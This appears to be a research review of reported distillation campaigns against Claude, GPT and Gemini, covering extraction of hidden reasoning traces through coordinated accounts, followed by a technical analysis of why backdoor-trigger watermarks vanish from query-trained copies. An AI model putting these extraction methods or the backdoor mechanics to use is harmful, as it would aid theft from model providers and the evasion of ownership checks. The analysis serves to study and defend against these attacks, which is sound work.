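The September figures total about 190 million exchanges. They cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company copied most intensively. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took two weeks, or more than 860,000 a day, while Moonshot's 23 million took up to three months. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack". *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that this accusation covered 22 April to 5 June, so the two Alibaba counts probably overlap.

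Much of this traffic was aimed at Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had already had success training small models on reasoning from its own large model. Some labs also took questions from their customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented Claude's answers to customers as coming from its own Kimi model and kept at least some of them for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

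OpenAI and Google made similar accusations in February. OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, as reported in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt that began in early July to obtain "protected reasoning", the reasoning traces that customers do not normally see. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI said that people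 working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

The US government took up the companies' accusations in April. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his warning that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

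On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also link particular campaigns to particular products, saying, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi-K3 model.

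### Replies from China

The Chinese government has denied the accusations and defended the technique. After the April memo, the embassy in Washington dismissed them as "baseless allegations", according to *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*. A day after the September advisory, the Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusation had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Later that month, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

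Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private. US and Chinese officials discussed the matter in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official familiar with the talks said the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

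The accused companies have left most of the public argument to others. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the state-run *Global Times*. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said the accusation against Alibaba was meant to hold back Chinese AI. He also said the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime too. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has extended an older narrative about stolen intellectual property to cover distillation, and predicts that this narrative will serve to justify further export controls and sanctions.

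Just Security argues for sanctions but takes seriously the charge that American companies are hypocritical to object to copying. They trained their own models on text collected from the internet, often without asking its owners. That charge concerns whether the copying is fair, not whether it took place.

### How much did the copying help?

The US agencies make the strongest claim, inferring from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' model development. A US official gave Reuters a similar opinion, that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

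Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and that she thought it clearly helped them (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She also said that public information did not show how much it helped, and that it was unlikely to be the main factor. In her account, distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training, but it can't produce a whole model.

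Toner spoke before the September figures, which show much more traffic, were released. They don't settle her question, because the number of queries is a poor measure of what a student model learns. The *s1* team needed only 1,000 well-chosen traces, and even DeepSeek's February total, the smallest of the three, was 150 times that. But the copies of ChatGPT that Gudibande and colleagues made learned mostly its style.

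The counts also mix several uses of Claude, so they could be too high as a measure of training data. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu went into cleaning up material the company had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. When Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, some of the exchanges may only have supplied those customers with answers, since Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. But the counts could also be too low, because they leave out conversations that a lab bought from someone else and any campaign that Anthropic failed to notice.

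The volume of tokens is also weak evidence for the agencies' inference. Toner puts a frontier model's training data at several trillion words, so billions of tokens would be a small part of the total. A small amount of good material can have a large effect late in training, as in *s1*, but the benefit then depends on what the material contains and how the lab uses it. Just Security makes much the same point and adds that outsiders can hardly measure the gain.

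Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. This makes a large benefit plausible but doesn't show that Alibaba or Moonshot got one, because that depends on their starting models and what they did with the data.

The most direct way to measure how much distillation helped would be to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the collected answers and one without. DeepSeek ran a similar test with its own teacher model, comparing a student distilled from it with a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. Only the accused companies could run such a test on their products. Until one does, the evidence supports Toner's position better than the agencies'. The labs probably gained something, given the effort they made, but nobody has publicly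 shown that distillation helped them more than their other work.

The benefit may also build up over time. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers secure further gains with each new generation of American models they distill, just as AI begins to speed up AI research.

### How strong is the attribution?

Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to particular labs with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical data attached to the queries, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour. Anthropic traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within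 24 hours.

If these details are right, they make a strong case. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely on its account. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the accused companies are its competitors and it used the findings in its February post to argue for restricting chip exports to China. OpenAI has disclosed less than Anthropic. It cited no technical evidence in its post for blaming Moonshot, and it told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

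Several accusers agree, which is some evidence for their claims. But their accounts are not fully independent, because the companies share information about these campaigns and the agencies may have drawn on the companies' records.

Some details in the agencies' advisory are also puzzling. It says that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data taken from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the stated period and well after R1 first appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but the two release dates would still fall outside the stated period. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive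 licence. Nobody needs a fraudulent account to train on its answers, so it is hard to see why it belongs on a list of extracted models.

Anthropic could also have misattributed individual exchanges. Resellers mix distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts that Alibaba used. Such errors could move exchanges from one company's total to another's without casting doubt on the campaign as a whole.

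Authorised and unauthorised distillation can look the same in a single query. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which an ordinary business might well send. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Academic researchers also train models on commercial models' answers, and Toner notes that people largely accept this as long as the result does not compete with the original. Whether distillation is authorised depends on the provider's terms and the purpose of the queries, and the provider may not be able to see that purpose.

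Some evidence comes from Chinese developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records, and found distillation from American models in mainstream industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An earlier Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents. These documents independently confirm the general practice that American companies describe, but not the fraudulent accounts or the hundreds of millions of exchanges. The government records encourage distillation but contain no instruction to use American models.

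No public attribution appears to rest on a watermark found in a copy. Anthropic's case rests mainly on traffic to its own service, which shows who collected the answers but is weaker evidence of which finished model learned from them. A watermark in a released model could show that the model learned from those answers, even if its developer, like SenseTime, bought the transcripts from a vendor. The mark would first have to pass from the answers into the copy.

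## Why does a watermark unrelated to the task disappear from the copy?

A copy learns from the victim's answers, so a watermark can reach it only through them. A watermark made of trigger inputs shows up in the answers to those inputs, which the attacker does not know and has no reason to send. Jia and colleagues used this observation to explain why such watermarks disappear.

The owner trains the victim on both the task and the triggers, which have arranged answers. The attacker wants a model for the task and sends inputs from the task distribution. The victim answers these much as an unmarked model would, because the owner wanted a mark that would not disturb the task. The attacker's training data therefore contain no information about the triggers, so the copy does not learn the arranged answers. Because the triggers are unrelated to the task, the victim can learn them without getting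 worse at the task, and the copy can perform the task without them.

Jia and colleagues assume a strong attacker who has the victim's training inputs (without their labels), knows the architecture and knows that the owner uses a watermark. The attacker lacks only the trigger. But even an attacker who knows none of this will probably get a copy without the watermark just by querying the model with ordinary inputs.

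A stricter version of the argument holds however the copy learns. If a marked model and an unmarked one give identical answers to every query the attacker sends, the attacker collects the same data from both, and the same training produces the same copy. A copy of the marked model then can't give the arranged answers more often than a copy of the unmarked one, provided that nothing else the attacker uses, such as the starting weights, depends on the owner's secret. If the arranged labels are random, the copy will match them only by chance. If the triggers are made by adding a pattern, it will often match fewer, because a copy that never learned that a white square overrides the digit will classify the image as the digit it shows. Jia and colleagues frequently found that unmarked models gave the arranged answer at rates well below chance.

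In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed backdoor watermarks using only public data and the model's answers. They rejected the earlier claim by Adi and colleagues that a backdoor is hard to remove without knowing the triggers. That claim fits a thief who starts from the marked weights, but an attacker who trains a new network has no mark to remove.

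### A network with two inputs

Jia and colleagues illustrate how the watermark disappears with a network small enough to check by hand. Each task input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, the owner wants the network to output 1 for any input with $x_2=-1$. No task input has a negative $x_2$, so these triggers are out-of-distribution.

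With $R(z)=\max(0,z)$ for a ReLU unit and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ to turn the total into a score, the victim is

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1\big)$$

A score above 0.5 means the answer 1. On a task input, all three units pass on what they receive, and the total is

$$x_1+2x_2-(x_2+2)+1=x_1+x_2-1$$

This is above zero exactly when the two numbers add up to more than 1, so the victim does its task perfectly. At $x_2=-1$, the second unit outputs 0 and the third outputs 1. The total is then $x_1-1+1=x_1$, and the score is $\sigma(x_1)$, which is above 0.5 for any positive $x_1$, so the victim also gives the arranged answer.

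The attacker sends pairs between 0 and 1 and trains a network of the same shape on the answers. The result is

$$\hat f(x)=\sigma\big(0.96R(x_1)+1.08R(x_2)-1\big)$$

This is close to $\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)$ on the task. But at $x_2=-1$ the middle term is zero, so the score is $\sigma(0.96x_1-1)$. Even at $x_1=1$ the score is only $\sigma(-0.04)$, or about 0.49, so the copy outputs 0 on every trigger. The table gives the scores for a few inputs.

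| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Kind of input | Victim's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8) | task | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | task | 0.378 | 0.381 |
| (0.5, −1) | trigger | 0.622 | 0.373 |
| (1, −1) | trigger | 0.731 | 0.490 |

A mark can disappear from the copy even when the victim uses the same units for it as for the task. The third unit, which carries the mark, is active on every task input and contributes to every task answer. The mark arises because the second unit switches off below $x_2=0$ while the third stays on down to $-2$. The attacker never sees this difference. On task inputs, it sees only the combined effect of the two units, which a single unit could produce equally well. Jia and colleagues say that training on trigger data would update only the third unit, but the first unit is also active whenever $x_1$ is positive, so every unit that responds to these triggers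 also serves the task.

The example also shows what the answers leave open. Consider a whole family of networks, one for each value of a number $m$:

$$\sigma\big(R(x_1)+(1+m)R(x_2)-m\,R(x_2+2)+2m-1\big)$$

On task inputs, $m$ cancels out and every member gives $\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)$. At $x_2=-1$, the score is $\sigma(x_1+m-1)$. The victim is the member with $m=1$. With $m=0$ the mark is gone, and with $m=2$ it is stronger than in the victim. The attacker cannot tell these networks apart with task queries, however many it makes and however precise the scores are. Which network the attacker gets must therefore depend on something other than the victim's answers.

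### Why training leaves some answers alone

In a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the starting weights decide it. Training repeatedly picks a query $x$, compares the copy's answer with the victim's, and changes the weights a little:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\eta\,e\,x$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $e$ a number that depends on the error. With the squared error, $e$ is the difference between the two answers. With cross-entropy, it is the difference between the two scores, or between the copy's score and a hard label. In all these cases, the change in the weights is a multiple of the query itself. After any number of steps, the weights are therefore the starting weights $w_0$ plus some combination of the queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

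$$w=w_0+c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n$$

Now take a trigger $t$ that is orthogonal to every query, which means that $x_i\cdot t=0$ for each $i$. Multiplying the equation by $t$ removes every term except the first:

$$w\cdot t=w_0\cdot t$$

The copy's answer to the trigger is the one it gave before training.

Suppose the victim computes $3x_1+5x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ again stand for the two parts of one input. All the attacker's queries have $x_2=0$, and the trigger is (0, 1), for which the victim outputs 5. The copy starts with both weights at zero. For the query (1, 0) the victim outputs 3, and with a step size of 0.5 the copy's first weight goes from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.25, and on towards 3. Each change to its second weight is multiplied by $x_2=0$, so that weight stays at 0. The finished copy matches the victim on every query but outputs 0 for the trigger.

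Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what a linear student learns from a teacher's confidence scores when it starts from zero. If there are fewer queries than input features, it ends up with the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the queries, which is the set of all their combinations. It learns the part of the teacher that the queries reveal, and the rest stays at zero. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, extend the result to any starting weights. If $w_*$ are the teacher's weights and $P$ is the projection onto the span, training leads to

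$$\hat w=w_0+P(w_*-w_0)$$

This formula also explains why a mark can last much longer in a stolen model than in a copy. A thief who has the weights and trains them further starts with $w_0=w_*$, which includes the mark. Training on task inputs doesn't change the weights in directions orthogonal to those inputs, so any part of the mark in those directions remains. An attacker who trains a copy from unrelated weights keeps the values of those starting weights in the same directions, so the copy doesn't acquire that part of the mark.

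Phuong and Lampert also show, however, that the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly if there are at least as many queries as features and the inputs vary in every direction. In the example, one extra query with a small second part, such as (1, 0.1), would be enough. The victim answers 3.5, and the only weights that fit both this answer and the earlier one are 3 and 5. The copy would then answer 5 to the trigger, although nobody sent a query close to it. So a mark in a linear model that returns exact scores is lost only if the queries miss its direction completely.

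With images this can easily happen. The update for a pixel's weight is the error times the pixel's brightness, so a pixel that is black in every query, with brightness zero, keeps its starting weight. Let $x$ be a picture of a digit on a black background, and let $s$ be a white square in the corner, where no query has anything but black. The answer to the marked picture has two parts:

$$w\cdot(x+s)=w\cdot x+w\cdot s$$

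The copy learns the first part, which reads the digit, and leaves the second at its starting value.

The derivation also applies to the lightweight classifiers that Poursiami and colleagues tested. These classifiers represent each encoded input and each class as a long list of numbers. After a mistake, training adds a multiple of the encoded input to the list for the right class and subtracts a multiple of it from the list for the wrong class. Each class's list in a fresh copy is therefore its starting value plus a combination of the encoded queries. The copies reproduced much of the task but carried no mark that passed the ownership test. The triggers were geometric patterns or random numbers, which need not be exactly orthogonal to the queries once encoded, so the mark can be lost even when the derivation's condition does not hold exactly.

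### The same argument for deep networks

A deep network is not linear in its inputs, but for small changes it is nearly linear in its weights. Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, use this to analyse distillation. Let $f(x;w)$ be the raw output of a network with one output, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights at the start of training. It lists how much the answer to $x$ would change if each weight changed slightly. Then

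$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\varphi(x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The derivation for linear models goes through again with $\varphi(x)$ in place of $x$. One training step on a query $x$ changes the answer to a trigger $t$ by

$$\Delta f(t)\approx-\eta\,e\,k(t,x),\qquad k(t,x)=\varphi(t)\cdot\varphi(x)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how strongly learning about one input affects the answer to another. If $k(t,x)$ is zero for every query $x$, training doesn't change the copy's answer to the trigger $t$.

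In practice the kernel is seldom exactly zero, so the answer to the trigger does move. Where it ends up follows from Ji and Zhu's formula for the final weights. Let $z$ be the list of the victim's raw outputs on the queries and $z_0$ the list of the copy's outputs before training. Let $K$ be the table of kernel values between all pairs of queries, and $k_t$ the list of kernel values between the trigger and each query. Then

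$$\hat f(t)\approx f(t;w_0)+k_t^{\top}K^{-1}(z-z_0)$$

The victim's answer to the trigger does not appear in this formula. Suppose there is one query, with $k(x,x)=1$ and $k(t,x)=0.3$. If the copy starts at zero and the victim's output on the query is 4, the copy's output on the trigger ends at 1.2, whether the victim's own output on the trigger was 5 or −5. The mark can influence the copy only through $z$, so it must also have changed the victim's answers to ordinary inputs. It did for the query (1, 0.1), where the weight behind the mark added 0.5 to the answer.

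Overlap between triggers and queries can therefore weaken the watermark. A handwritten 1 with a white square in the corner looks much like any other handwritten 1, so its kernel values with ordinary 1s are probably large. Training the copy on ordinary 1s moves its answer for the marked image towards "1" and away from the label the owner chose.

The approximation is accurate only for very wide networks, whose gradients hardly change during training. The gradients of ordinary networks do change, so the formula is a guide to how their copies behave, not a proof.

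*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar kernel to study how training on one set of outputs changes another set in the same network. In that analysis, structured inputs can have gradients nearly orthogonal to those of the task data, in which case training on one has almost no effect on the outputs for the other. The gradients of random noise overlap with those of nearly all inputs. If this carries over to watermarks, an attacker who queries with noise is more likely to pick up a trigger response than one who sends only photographs relevant to the task.

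### A theorem about orthogonal outputs

In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) model the victim as a linear model with several outputs, $y=\theta x$, where $\theta$ is a table of weights. The attacker computes the copy's weights $\hat\theta$ from the queries and answers it has collected. By their theorem, if every answer the attacker received is orthogonal to the victim's answers on some other set of inputs, such as the triggers, the copy can't reproduce those other answers.

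The attacker estimates the weights by multiplying the table of answers by the pseudo-inverse of the table of queries, a standard way of solving such equations. The copy's output on any input is then a weighted sum of the answers the attacker collected. If those answers are all orthogonal to $y$, the sum is too, so it can't equal $y$ unless $y$ is zero. For example, suppose the victim returns the pair $(3x_1,\,5x_2)$ and the attacker only sends queries with $x_2=0$. The answers are all multiples of (3, 0), so the copy can only return multiples of (3, 0) and can't reproduce the victim's answer to the trigger (0, 1), which is (0, 5).

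This condition differs from the one in the linear derivation because it concerns the victim's outputs, not the inputs. It does not cover the victim $3x_1+5x_2$, whose answers to (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the single numbers 3 and 5. Their product is 15, so they are not orthogonal, yet the copy loses the mark. The theorem is also worded too strongly. As stated, it means that no weights inferred from the queries can work, but the victim's own weights fit both the queried answers and the trigger answers. The proof rules out only the solution that the pseudo-inverse gives.

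The condition will also seldom hold for the watermarks in use, because their triggers are labelled with ordinary classes. If the victim model has been trained to classify a swirl of colour as "automobile", its output for the swirl will be much like its output for a real automobile, and the attacker will surely send some images of automobiles. Xiao and colleagues apply the idea more widely, arguing that a mark is not copied if the network's internal representations of triggers and queries are orthogonal at any layer. That is closer to the condition on inputs, since each layer's output is the next layer's input, but their theorem does not prove the claim for deep networks.

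### Do marked networks keep the mark apart from the task?

All these arguments assume that the victim's answers on the task carry almost no trace of the watermark. Jia and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside marked networks. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 units on MNIST digits, some marked with the white square, and recorded how often each unit was active for ordinary and for marked digits. Different units responded to the two kinds, and fewer responded to the marked ones, probably because spotting a square is easier than reading a digit. A deeper network showed the same pattern. In another test, the marked digits formed their own cluster in the last hidden layer, well away from the real 7s, although the network had learned to label both "7".

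Jia and colleagues conclude that training roughly splits the network into two sub-models, one for the task and one for the watermark. In a network with one hidden layer, the kernel shows why learning the watermark barely affects the task. An inactive ReLU unit has no gradient, so if two inputs activate different units, training on one hardly changes the answer to the other. Learning the white square therefore leaves the answers to ordinary digits almost unchanged, and the attacker sees almost no trace of the watermark in them. The maps describe only the victim, though, and a fresh copy that hasn't learned the square may well use the same units for a digit with or without it.

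Yang, Dang and Chang (2019) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, based on the order in which a network learns. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 random images with random labels. It learned the main features of the photographs first and memorised the random images later. They inferred that the connections holding the watermark are largely independent of those used for the task, so distillation, which only has to preserve accuracy, drops them.

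The order can also be the reverse. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that a network learns a simple, obvious trigger much faster than the task. The two findings are compatible, because a fixed pattern gives the network one easy rule, while random labels force it to memorise each image separately. In both cases, learning the task and learning the trigger or random labels interfered little with each other. In the later paper, a stronger trigger soon made the backdoor work almost every time, and accuracy on clean data barely changed.

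Research on backdoor attacks also supports this, with exceptions. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that found a key characteristic of backdoors is that their gradients are orthogonal to those of the ordinary task, which means the kernel is zero. But *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that some attacks have low orthogonality. It also notes that triggers tend to form separate clusters inside a network, but that Qi and colleagues designed two attacks as counter-examples. The separation is therefore a common result of ordinary training on unusual triggers, and an owner may be able to avoid it.

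### What the argument does not rule out

The victim's answers on the task do not determine how the copy responds to a trigger, so the watermark could still survive. In the family of two-input networks, the copy could have had any value of $m$, including the owner's. The watermark disappears if, in addition, the answers contain no trace of it and nothing else in the copy's training depends on it.

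The first condition holds exactly in that network, since the marked victim and an unmarked one give identical scores on every task input. Real networks meet it only approximately. The marked networks of Adi and colleagues were about as accurate as unmarked ones, but accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right. Two networks can choose the same class for every photograph and still return different confidence scores, and training on triggers may shift those scores slightly. Full scores include any such shift, but hard labels reflect it only where it changes the top class, so a copy made from labels should be less likely to inherit the mark. None of the derivations establishes how large the shift has to be before the copy learns anything from it.

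The second condition can fail when the copy and the original have different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a language model can pick up a preference from another model's answers on unrelated topics. The effect was strong when both models had the same starting weights and usually much weaker when they didn't.

Many attackers also query the model with inputs from outside the task distribution, such as unrelated photographs, generated pictures or noise, and some of these may resemble the triggers. A functionally equivalent copy reproduces the watermark in full because it matches the original on every input, including the triggers.

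## How often do such watermarks disappear in experiments?

In most published tests on image and sound classifiers, the copied model gives the watermark's labels to trigger inputs at about the rate expected by chance, or a few percentage points above it. Results for graph neural networks are more mixed, and some watermarks survive. All these tests follow the same basic procedure, in which researchers train a watermarked victim model, copy it through queries, and send the trigger inputs to both models.

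### Before and after copying

Jia and colleagues ran this test on an ordinary watermark to compare it with their own. In the simplest case, they added a small square to pictures of one class and trained the victim to assign them to another class. For recordings of ten spoken words, they either overwrote an eighth of each recording with a tone or put two squares on its spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. The attacker then had the victim label its own training inputs and trained a new network on those labels.

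The table gives the results for the ordinary watermark. The success rates are what remains after subtracting the rate for unmarked models.

| Dataset | Accuracy, victim / copy | Watermark success rate, victim / copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.03% / 98.79% | 99.98% / 0.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 90.48% / 89.80% | 98.76% / 8.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 91.64% / 91.05% | 75.60% / 5.68% |
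| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.11% / 97.30% | 98.67% / 3.55% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 85.82% / 81.62% | 19.90% / 7.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 54.11% / 47.42% | 8.37% / 8.31% |

In the first four rows, the victim models had learned the watermark well, with an average success rate of about 93 percent. Their copies averaged under 5 percent, and each copy lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The mark on MNIST, a small square on an ordinary digit, vanished more completely than any other, so a trigger doesn't have to be a strange image to disappear.

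Copies of the smaller Fashion-MNIST network had the highest watermark success rate, at 8.96 percent, but the reported spread was 8.28 points, so some copies probably kept almost none of the watermark. An owner with enough triggers could detect a rate consistently a few points above that of unmarked models, but Jia and colleagues judged the rate too low in many cases to support a claim of ownership.

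The CIFAR rows are weak evidence about loss, because the victims had hardly learned the mark. On CIFAR-100, the rate barely changed, from 8.37 to 8.31 percent, but the spreads were 13 and 15 points, larger than the rates themselves, so there was no reliable mark to lose. The photographs don't explain this, since the CIFAR networks of Adi and colleagues learned all 100 of their triggers. Jia and colleagues report an average of 5.77 percent for the six sets of copies, which includes these two rows. Without them, the average is 4.6 percent.

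### The same data, with and without the victim's weights

An attacker who holds a model's weights affects a watermark very differently from one who can only send queries. Poursiami and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on the same victim models. Besides the lightweight classifiers described earlier, they watermarked conventional neural networks with 50 triggers each. They set aside a fifth of each training set for the attacker, and the owner never trained on it.

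In one test, the attacker stole the weights and trained the network further on this data. In the other, the attacker sent the same inputs to the victim and used the hard labels it returned to train a new network with the same architecture. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Triggers matched by the victim | After further training | By a fresh copy | Expected by chance | Copy's agreement with the victim |
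|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 98.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.7 | 49.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 91.59% |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 93.46% |
| UCI-HAR (smartphone motion data) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 90.82% |

Further training did not remove any of the watermarks, but no copy passed even the looser version of the ownership test. With three copies and 50 triggers each, there were only 150 answers per dataset, so the test could have missed a small remnant of the watermark like those in Jia and colleagues' copies.

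A watermark that survives changes to the weights may therefore still be useless against copying. The networks also kept an average of 49.3 to 50 of the owner's triggers when an attacker trained a second watermark into them. The team then ran one of the lightweight classifiers on a chip with a reduced supply voltage and a clock fast enough to cause computing errors. Its accuracy fell by 4.5 to 22 points, depending on the dataset, but it matched 25 to 41 of its 50 triggers. Fresh copies of the same type of classifier, which made no such errors, matched only 4 to 8.

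Even when an attacker has the model's weights, whether a watermark survives depends on the removal method. Ordinary further training is a mild attack. Lukas and colleagues tried stronger ones, such as pruning the units that ordinary inputs rarely activate, and found one that worked against nearly every watermark they tested.

### An earlier comparison on larger pictures

That comparison, presented at a security conference in 2022, covered eleven watermarking schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Four of them use triggers chosen independently of the trained model: the abstract images of Adi and colleagues and the three kinds of trigger that Zhang and colleagues proposed. The use of ImageNet makes the study especially useful, because most other tests use small images and few classes.

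In the experiments by Lukas and colleagues, the attacker had the full training set without its labels, obtained the victim's confidence scores for every picture, and trained a new network from scratch. The researchers counted a mark as removed if the copy's success rate fell below a threshold set with unmarked models and the copy lost no more than five points of accuracy. By this standard, all four marks disappeared on both datasets. They also disappeared when the copy had a different architecture from the victim.

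Theory leaves open whether full confidence scores contain enough of a trace for the copy to pick up the mark. In these tests, they didn't contain enough to keep any of the four above its threshold. A pass-or-fail standard can't show whether a weaker trace remained.

On ImageNet, the watermark made by adding noise to pictures disappeared when the attacker trained a copy from scratch, but survived when the attacker started from a network already trained on other photographs. The other three watermarks disappeared both times.

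Removing a mark this way took little computing time but required a lot of data. Training a network on ImageNet from scratch took about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost $43. Starting from the pretrained network cut this to 23 hours and about $10. The attacker needed at least 500,000 suitable pictures for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, about 20,000 were enough, or 5,000 when starting from the pretrained network.

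### Graph networks keep some of their marks

*GraphIP-Bench*, the 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, applies its twelve attacks to networks with four different embedded watermarks. On the graph of computer products, all four watermarks worked perfectly in the victim, but their typical success rates in the copies were 0, 10.0, 14.7 and 59.2 percent. The rates of 10.0 and 14.7 percent are close to chance.

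BackdoorWM, the mark that reached 59.2 percent, gives a few items in the graph unusual feature values and trains the network to put them in a class chosen in advance. Its survival depended heavily on the graph. The median survival rate across the twelve attacks was about 70 percent on a graph of Amazon product ratings, but about 5 percent on RomanEmpire, where linked items tend to belong to different classes.

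Zhao and colleagues suspected that critics would blame their choice of attacks, so they also tested BackdoorWM under the conditions its inventors had used. These conditions favour the watermark because the copy has the victim's architecture and learns from the victim's softened confidence scores. The table gives typical results from five runs per graph and includes an untrained network for comparison.

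| Graph | Victim | Copy | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Computers | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Photo | 87.5% | 37.5% | 10% |
| CiteSeer | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| RomanEmpire | 100% | 0% | 7.3% |

Two of the five runs on Computers should not count. In these, training with the watermark left the victim giving the same answer to every input, and it was right less than 10 percent of the time. The copy learned to do the same, so it gave the arranged answer without having learned any response to the triggers. The benchmark's count of five successful transfers out of five includes both runs. Without them the median is still 70 percent, because the other three runs scored 80, 70 and 30 percent.

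The PubMed result is also weaker than it looks. In the twelve-attack tests, the reported averages and spreads for BackdoorWM on PubMed and CiteSeer are consistent with each run scoring either 0 or 100 percent, which would happen if the owner had only one trigger. If the later test also used one trigger, PubMed's 100 percent means that most of five copies answered a single question correctly. By the benchmark's own criterion, the mark was effective in only three of the five.

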